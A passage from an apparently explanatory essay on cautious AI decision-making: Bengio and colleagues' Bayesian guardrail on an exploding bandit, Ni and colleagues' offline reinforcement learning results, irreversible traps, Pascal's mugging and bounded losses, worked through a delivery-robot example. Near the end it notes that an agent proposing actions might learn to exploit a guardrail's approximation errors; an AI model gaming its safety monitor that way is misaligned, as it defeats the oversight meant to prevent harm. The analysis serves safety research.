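They ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at several limits. With the cheating guardrail, explosions were very rare at low limits but common at a limit of 10 per cent, because an agent that takes a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 pulls has a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. The averaging guardrail prevented every explosion at low limits. At higher limits it allowed many, and the agent generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

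The α rule's results depended strongly on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more by taking these risks, up to the point where explosions ended too many episodes early. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little reward. The product rule was about as cautious as the α rule with a low α.

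The starting position shows why a small α blocks so many arms. All the theories have equal weight, so the rule keeps about 1/α of them. If α is below 1/1,024, it keeps them all, including the theory that every feature adds to the reward. For an arm with five features, that theory predicts an average reward of 5 and an 81 per cent chance of an explosion on each pull, while the average chance over all the theories is 14 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, the guardrail allows arms with at most two features. About 57 per cent of episodes have no such arm and end before the first pull. Averaging over the theories allows arms with up to four features, and at least one arm qualifies in 99 per cent of episodes.

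Evidence corrects this too slowly. A 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so the guardrail drops a theory only when the odds against it reach about 20,000 to 1. If a theory's prediction for an arm is wrong by 1 unit of reward, reaching those odds typically takes about 20 pulls of that arm, and an episode has only 25 pulls. In this game, the guarantee therefore holds only for values of α that make the guardrail nearly useless.

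At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. This is probably because two effects roughly cancel. Taking the highest estimate makes the guardrail more cautious than averaging, while dropping the less probable theories makes it less cautious, because some of those theories predict harm.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the α rule's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With a large α, this happened much more often than the theory guarantees, but the good overall figure came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50 per cent, the estimate was usually too low. This is a serious weakness, because the dangerous arms are the most important ones for a guardrail to block.

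The experiment probably overstates how much a delivery robot would lose by being cautious. In the bandit, reward and danger rise together, so any guardrail that avoids danger also reduces reward. But the robot has a safe alternative that is only 2 units worse.

### An agent without built-in pessimism

Ni and colleagues make the strongest experimental case against building in pessimism. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent is trained only on a fixed record of past behaviour. Most offline methods penalise actions that the record does not cover.

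The example of the two slot machines shows how many wins an agent can miss when it is penalised for disagreement among its models. The agent's record contains 1,000 plays of one machine, which pays half the time, and none of the other. The models in the ensemble disagreed roughly ten times as much about the unknown machine as about the known one. A large enough penalty therefore keeps the agent on the known machine for all 100 plays, and it wins about 50 times even if the other machine pays 99 per cent of the time. An averaging agent that tries the other machine five times gives up about 2.5 wins if that machine almost never pays, but can gain more than 40 if it nearly always does.

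They then tested their averaging method on 33 datasets of simulated robot tasks. The table compares its average scores with those of the best cautious method that uses a world model. A random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

| Tasks | Datasets | Averaging | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Running and hopping (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
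| Handling objects with a robot arm | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Ni and colleagues describe their method as competitive, which is accurate for the first row but overstates the results in the last. The method had the best average score to date on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. It did best when the recorded behaviour was poor or fairly varied. It was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 datasets that showed decent behaviour but little variety. A delivery robot's record of thousands of similar, uneventful trips looks most like those 15 datasets.

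They also added penalties of different sizes to their own method. On the 12 D4RL datasets, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a small one and 57.4 with the largest. Mild pessimism therefore did not lower the average score, although in the maze even the smallest penalty ruined performance. On one hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The best size varied across datasets, so a designer could not pick a safe value in advance.

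Another common precaution is to keep rollouts short so that errors cannot build up, but here it did more damage than the penalties. The method stops a rollout when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the data. Lowering that threshold to a level that 10 per cent of the data exceeded cut the average D4RL score from 80.1 to 22.5. With a short rollout, the agent has to estimate the reward that would follow, and without a penalty its estimates were far too high.

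### When failure only ends an episode

These benchmarks measure average performance well, but the penalty for failure in them is small. If the simulated hopper falls, it loses the rest of that episode's reward and starts again. In some tasks, nothing the agent does can end an episode early.

Suppose a bold policy earns 110 points in most episodes but fails in 5 per cent of them and earns nothing in those. A cautious policy always earns 100. If the simulator resets after each failure, the bold policy is better, with an average of 104.5. If the first failure destroys the robot, the bold policy completes an average of 19 episodes and earns about 2,090 points in total, while the cautious policy earns 100,000 over 1,000 episodes.

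The tests are also too small to detect rare failures. Outside the maze, each score comes from six training runs with 20 episodes each. A policy that failed once in 1,000 episodes would have an 89 per cent chance of completing all 120 without a failure. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by checking performance in the true environment. This is common practice, and the competing methods were tuned the same way, but nobody can tune a real robot's caution like this, because the robot could crash during the checks.

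So the results do not show that averaging is safe where harm is permanent, and Ni and colleagues do not claim this. They recommend their method for settings where the agent can adapt during use, and suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical. Cohen and Hutter give a theoretical reason for the distinction. In an environment that may contain traps (mistakes the agent cannot undo), no learning method can guarantee a limit on how much it will lose compared with the best policy.

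### Remedies for overcaution

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor to demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. These demonstrations are evidence against models that wrongly predict harm. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that its mentor would never take, so if the operator never uses the canal path, the robot probably won't either. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that such an agent could still do better than a human mentor, because people often overlook patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, and a "99 per cent pessimistic" agent could use them.

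However, gathering dangerous information can still cause harm when a mentor does it. If models A and B are equally probable, a trip on the fast route has an expected loss of 50 units whoever is driving, unless the operator can recognise ice. Having the operator watch and step in is an even weaker safeguard. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who would never stumble into a disaster may not recognise the actions that lead to one.

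The designer can also limit the plausible set, but in the exploding bandit, raising α to do this mostly gave up safety for reward. It is better to let evidence remove mistaken models where it can. For example, a model that predicts crashes on both routes loses weight each time someone takes the detour without crashing. But a model that predicts disaster only from actions nobody has tried will fit the record perfectly, so the designer can exclude it only by judging it implausible.

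Running a safe test first, when one exists, avoids this problem. The operator could send a cart worth 500 units along the fast route instead of a robot whose crash costs 100,000. At even odds on the ice, the expected loss per trip is then 0.25 units instead of 50. The cart has to slip where the robot would, so its weight and tyres should be similar. It also has to run in winter.

Another option is to plan for the worst case only where harm is irreversible, and to average over the models' predictions everywhere else. Suppose some of the robot's models predict that a new street saves 5 units, and others predict that it wastes 3. The robot can try the street, because a mistake would waste 3 units only once. If any model also predicts a crash there, the robot stays away. This allows worthwhile experiments like the one in the slot machine example, but not experiments that might cause a crash.

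This reduces needless caution about harmless outcomes, but it doesn't keep the system from overestimating the risk of serious ones. The guardrail in the exploding bandit checked only for explosions and still blocked almost everything when α was small. Someone also has to decide which outcomes are irreversible, whereas Cohen and Hutter designed their agent so that nobody would need to list the disasters in advance. A delivery robot has few enough irreversible outcomes that listing them seems worthwhile.

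### Far-fetched models with enormous stakes

An agent that weighs losses by probability has a different problem. A very improbable model can still determine the agent's choice if the predicted loss is large enough, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits the idea to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Someone threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a small amount of resources. The AI gives in even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 10¹² chance that the threat is credible.

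Suppose the delivery robot receives a message threatening a loss of 10¹⁵ units unless it gives up a parcel worth 50. If the robot gives the threat a probability of 1 in 10¹², refusing has an expected loss of 1,000 units, so a robot that averages over its models gives up the parcel. A worst-case planner with β at 0.999 ignores the threat because the threat's weight is too low. The β rule doesn't take stakes into account, which is a drawback in the ice example but an advantage here.

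With infinitely many models, the expected loss can be infinite. Suppose the n-th model has a weight of 1/2ⁿ and predicts a loss of 3ⁿ. Its contribution to the expected loss is 1.5ⁿ, which grows with n, so the total is infinite. If every plan has an infinite expected loss, the agent cannot rank them by expected loss. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that if an agent considers every computable hypothesis and its measure of value is computable, its expected values converge only if that measure is bounded. The proof constructs hypotheses whose stakes grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

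De Blanc (2009) points out in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that an agent with such a prior cannot use expected utility to choose between policies if its measure of value is unbounded and depends on its perceptions. The simplest solution he gives is to bound the measure. Another is to consider fewer hypotheses, which the robot with models A, B and C already does. The robot would become vulnerable again if a language model could add hazards to its set without anyone checking them.

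If losses have an upper limit L, a model with weight w can add at most w × L to the expected loss. With a limit of 1 million units, the threat adds a millionth of a unit, and no single model with a weight below 2 in a million can justify a detour that adds 2 units of loss. A cap on losses therefore also sets a cutoff on weights, which rises in proportion to the loss from the precaution.

The drawback of capping losses is that the agent treats all losses at or above the cap as equal. Suppose the cap is 1 million units, and one route has a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 million while another has a 0.99 per cent chance of losing 1 billion. The agent prefers the second route, because it counts both losses as 1 million and the second is slightly less likely.

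Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of weighing tiny probabilities against enormous values has uncomfortable implications. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working.

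Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every exchange reckless, and someone who refuses one, however large the gain, timid. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same choice arises with losses. A reckless agent accepts a large certain loss to avoid a minute chance of a vastly larger one, while an agent who puts a cap on how bad things can get is timid. Beckstead and Thomas are particularly sceptical of such a cap, because an extra year of suffering does not seem to matter less after many others.

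This is a deep problem for a general theory of value but a smaller one for a delivery robot. If the robot cannot physically cause more than 10 million units of damage, a cap at that level changes only its response to models that predict impossible damage. Such a limit is much harder to find for a system that controls a power grid or helps design viruses.

A designer can instead have the robot ignore anything below a certain probability, but the result depends on whether the cutoff applies to events or to model weights. After 3,000 quiet trips, the averaged chance of a crash on the next fast trip is 47 in a million. If the robot ignored events with a chance below 1 in 10,000, it would disregard the crash and take the fast route, despite an expected loss of 4.7 units. If the same cutoff applied to model weights, the robot would keep B, which has a weight of 4.7 per cent, and drop the threat.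 But a model with a weight of 2 in 10,000 and a loss of 10¹⁵ units would still pass the cutoff and dominate the decision, so the robot also needs the cap.

### Computing time

Keeping many models of the same design takes fairly little computing time. Ni and colleagues measured the following times on one of their datasets, using a single graphics processor.

| Number of models | Time to train them |
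|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 hours |
| 32 | 1.7 hours |
| 128 | 6.0 hours |

Sixteen times as many models therefore took only five times as long. The time needed to consult them grew even less, because the processor runs the networks in parallel. A batch of 100 rollouts took 4.7 seconds with 5 models and 5.3 seconds with 100. The 100 networks are small, with fewer than 15 million parameters in total. The average D4RL score rose from 65.9 with 5 models to 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100.

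These savings depend on the networks being alike. For the delivery robot, 1,000 runs each of A and B take about 20 seconds in total, but 1,000 runs of C, at a minute each, take nearly 17 hours.

Worst-case planning takes extra computation to find the worst model, and this greatly slowed Bovy and colleagues' planner even with four models. Bengio and colleagues propose doing most of this computation in advance, by training a neural network that can quickly estimate the posterior or suggest cautious theories. They also consider replacing complete theories with partial ones, much as people imagine a few ways a plan could go wrong. Both shortcuts introduce errors, and an agent that proposes actions to the guardrail might learn to exploit them.

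The robot can avoid most of the delay by running C overnight. Eight hours is enough for 480 runs with the next day's forecast. If freezing weather is forecast and C predicts a crash on 5 per cent of such trips, about 24 of the runs will end in a crash, and the robot can plan on the detour before it leaves.
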